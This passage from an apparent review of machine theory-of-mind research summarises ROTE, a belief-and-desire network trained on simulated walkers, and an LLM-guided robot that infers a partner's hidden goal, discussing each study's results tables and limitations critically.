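Other systems automate different parts of the work. *AutoToM* (2025) presents a program that builds a new Bayesian model for each question. It selects which mental states and moments to include, generates hypotheses, and revises the model until it can answer confidently. Relying on confidence is risky because ignoring the possibility of false beliefs usually makes an observer more confident, as it did with the walker who passed an open café. Liao and colleagues also describe MindZero, which trains a model to make such inferences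 in a single step. Its training signal is a planner's estimates of how likely each action is. CLIPS keeps a conventional planner and, as *CEMIR vs. FISER* explains, uses a language model only to estimate how likely an instruction would be under each possible plan.

### Behaviour as a computer program

An observer may sometimes be able to predict what people will do without inferring their goals. Someone waiting at a crossing will probably walk when the light turns green, wherever they are going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes people's behaviour as short computer programs. Its method, ROTE, gives a language model a record of what an agent saw and did, and has it write many Python programs that might produce the same behaviour. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule and combines their predictions of the next action using those weights.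 As in a particle filter, it can replace unlikely programs with new ones.

Each program predicts one action at each step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each other action 0.02. If one program matches nine of an agent's ten actions and another matches seven, the first is 45 × 45 = 2,025 times as likely, given equal priors. Unlike the Boltzmann model, this rule gives every departure from the program the same probability.

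Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where agents move coloured blocks or patrol, and in a household simulator. The table gives each method's accuracy with whichever of three small language models worked best for it.

| Behaviour to predict | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
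| Language-model agents doing chores, next action | 54% | 33% | 5% |

AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models, which suggests that those models couldn't run it properly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well inverse planning works with a stronger model.

The human data came from ten people acting out ten routines the researchers had designed, such as patrolling a wall. This suits ROTE, which looks for routines. Another 25 people tried to predict these players' moves, and ROTE matched their accuracy overall. It did better than people on repetitive patterns and worse on tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

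ROTE could reuse the programs it inferred from an agent's behaviour in one maze to predict what the agent would do in another, and once it had the programs, each further prediction took almost no time. ROTE's test is also one of the few in this area to include real human inconsistency, because people departed from the routines.

But ROTE predicts only actions, as Jha and colleagues state. They suggest that this might amount to inferring beliefs if a belief is just a disposition to act in certain ways. The difference between predicting an action and knowing the reason for it matters to someone who wants to help. The program "go to café B every morning" doesn't show whether a walker prefers B or wrongly thinks that A has closed. The program resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores rewards.

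### Training on known beliefs and desires

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a network that can answer this kind of question. They simulated people walking to 24 places of six types, such as cafés, gyms and classrooms. Each person chooses a type of activity, picks a place of that type that they believe is open, and walks there by a nearly shortest route. All 24 places are open, but a person may believe that up to five are closed.

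The network uses ten of a person's earlier walks to estimate their preferences, and compares those walks with five recent ones to estimate their beliefs. If someone who often went to a certain café has stopped going, they may think it has closed. A final part predicts where the person is heading from only these two estimates and the current walk so far, so a researcher can change either estimate and see how the prediction changes. Because the people are simulated, the network can train on their true preferences and beliefs as well as their destinations.

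Doering and colleagues compared it with a near-optimal Bayesian baseline, which starts from how often the person has visited each place and then uses a Boltzmann rule that favours steps towards the destination. The table shows how often each method's first guess was right when familiar people held combinations of false beliefs that hadn't appeared in training.

| Method | 25% of walk seen | 50% | 75% | 100% |
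|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most visited place | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Network with separate beliefs and desires | 19% | 34% | 48% | 52% |
| Same training, but predictions can bypass the estimates | 16% | 28% | 40% | 44% |
| Bayesian baseline | 25% | 34% | 48% | 94% |

The network did about as well as the baseline in the middle of a walk but worse at the end, partly because it averages over the whole route, which makes the last step less distinct. With people who were not in its training data, it did worse than the baseline at every stage. Its lead over the version in the third row is also uncertain, because in a further set of runs on the ordinary test data, that version was right 25 per cent of the time and the network 20 per cent.

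The Bayesian baseline doesn't represent beliefs, so accuracy on this test depends more on knowing people's habits and routes than on knowing their minds. Removing the belief estimates from the network changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The network was also poor at finding false beliefs. It correctly judged whether a person believed a place was open or closed 76 per cent of the time, but always answering "open" would have been right about 86 per cent of the time. On F1, a score that balances false alarms against missed cases, it reached 33 to 39 per cent for places believed closed. Doering and colleagues point out that always answering "open" would score zero, but always answering "closed" would score about 24 per cent. When they made false beliefs more common, the network's score rose to 52 per cent, but always answering "closed" would then have scored about 46.

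Changing the estimated desires worked fairly well. Replacing them halfway through a walk with a typical preference for another activity raised the total predicted probability of places of that type by 13 to 34 percentage points. Changing the beliefs had much less effect. When the researchers marked a person's real destination as closed, its predicted probability fell by only 1.5 points for familiar people and 2.4 for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because nobody in the simulation sets off for a place they think is closed.

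This method infers goals, desires and beliefs, but with very uneven success. It learns its probabilities from correct answers that no real dataset contains. Doering and colleagues leave testing the calibration of these probabilities in new conditions to later work. The demonstrators could be misinformed, but they always walked sensibly towards their chosen destination.

### Building with a robot

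Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, tried goal inference with real people and a robot arm. A person and the robot stack nine coloured pieces in a task based on the board game La Boca. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their side, and the structure has to match both.

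The robot considers four pictures that the person might have and initially gives each a probability of 0.25. For each picture, a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, predicts what someone with that picture would do, then rates how well the prediction matches what the person has done. The robot uses these ratings as likelihoods in Bayes' rule. Other language-model components plan the next move and talk with the person, while ordinary code checks that a piece would fit and wouldn't fall.

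Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot, in random order:

| Robot | Average steps | Students who finished | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Program trained by reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

Trust had averaged 68.6 before the experiment. Four of the five students gave up on the third robot in frustration, so its figure of 10.2 steps comes mostly from unfinished attempts. In simulation, the same program finished every time, in five steps, with a partner trained alongside it, but failed all ten attempts with a language-model partner. Like the partners in the ToMCAT experiments, it depended heavily on having a familiar partner.

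The benefit of goal inference alone is the difference between the first two rows, which is 1.2 steps and 3.8 points of trust. With five people, that difference could easily be chance. Both of these robots could also talk, so a student could explain what they wanted. The average probability of the correct picture rose at each update, but the robot made only two updates per task. The study used real students, who could make mistakes, but didn't examine how those mistakes affected the robot's guesses.

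Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that a future robot could ask for clarification when it is unsure, and they list calibrated probabilities as another goal for later work. The robot would need calibrated probabilities to decide when to ask. Suppose a question takes one turn and a misplaced piece wastes three. If the robot assigns a 90 per cent probability to its guess about the person's goal, it calculates an expected loss of 0.3 turns from going ahead, so it doesn't ask. But if such guesses are right only 60 per cent of the time, going ahead loses 1.2 turns on average, and the robot should have asked.
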